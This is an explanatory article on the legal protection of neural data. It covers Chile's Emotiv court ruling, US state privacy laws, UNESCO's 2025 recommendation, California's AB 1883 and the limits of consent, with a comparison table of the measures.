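Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity and the information drawn from it. Guido Girardi, a former senator who had promoted the change, then bought a headset from the American company Emotiv. He found that the company stored his brain data and would not let him export the recordings without a paid licence. In August 2023, Chile's Supreme Court ordered Emotiv to delete his data and told the health and customs authorities to check whether the device met Chilean rules. The court held that using the data for research required specific consent, even if the company had removed his name. Rulings in Chile formally bind only the parties to the case, so the order did not require other companies to delete anything.

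The United States has no comprehensive federal privacy law. Antonopoulos explains in *Neural data as the newest frontier in data privacy* that the Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive uses of neural data only case by case and cannot directly regulate medical devices. Several states have therefore passed their own laws. Montana, for example, extended its genetic privacy law to neural data in October 2025.

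UNESCO's member states adopted a recommendation on neurotechnology in November 2025. It advises against using the technology on children and young people except for treatment, and warns against using it to monitor workers' productivity.

| Measure | Date | What it requires | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chile's constitutional amendment | In force since October 2021 | The law must protect brain activity and information from it | Leaves the details to other laws |
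| Colorado's privacy law | Covers neural data since August 2024 | Companies need consent to process neural data | Covers only data used, or meant to be used, to identify someone |
| California's privacy law | Covers neural data since January 2025 | Companies must limit some uses if a customer asks | Exempts many small companies |
| UNESCO's recommendation | Adopted in November 2025 | Governments must put it before their own authorities and report on their progress | Places no legal duty on companies |
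| Connecticut's privacy law | Covers neural data since July 2026 | Companies need consent to process neural data | Leaves out signals from nerves outside the brain and spinal cord |
| California's Assembly Bill 1883 | Signed in September 2026 | Employers must limit AI surveillance that infers emotions or collects nervous-system data | Protects people only as workers |

Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) reports that the governor signed Assembly Bill 1883 and a law that bars employers from relying only on automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers. Since February 2025, a related rule in the European Union's AI Act has banned systems that infer emotions from biometric data in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons.

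Consent gives workers and patients limited protection. A worker may agree because the employer expects it, and a paralysed patient may have no other way to speak. California's new law avoids this problem for workers by restricting employers directly. None of the measures in the table requires a company to keep an implant working after it stops selling the device.

Privacy laws for neural data also don't cover much of what software can learn about a person's mind. California's definition excludes information that a company infers from non-neural data. If a chatbot company infers from someone's messages that they are depressed, that inference does not count as neural data, although it may reveal more than a headset could. Other privacy rules may still cover the inference.
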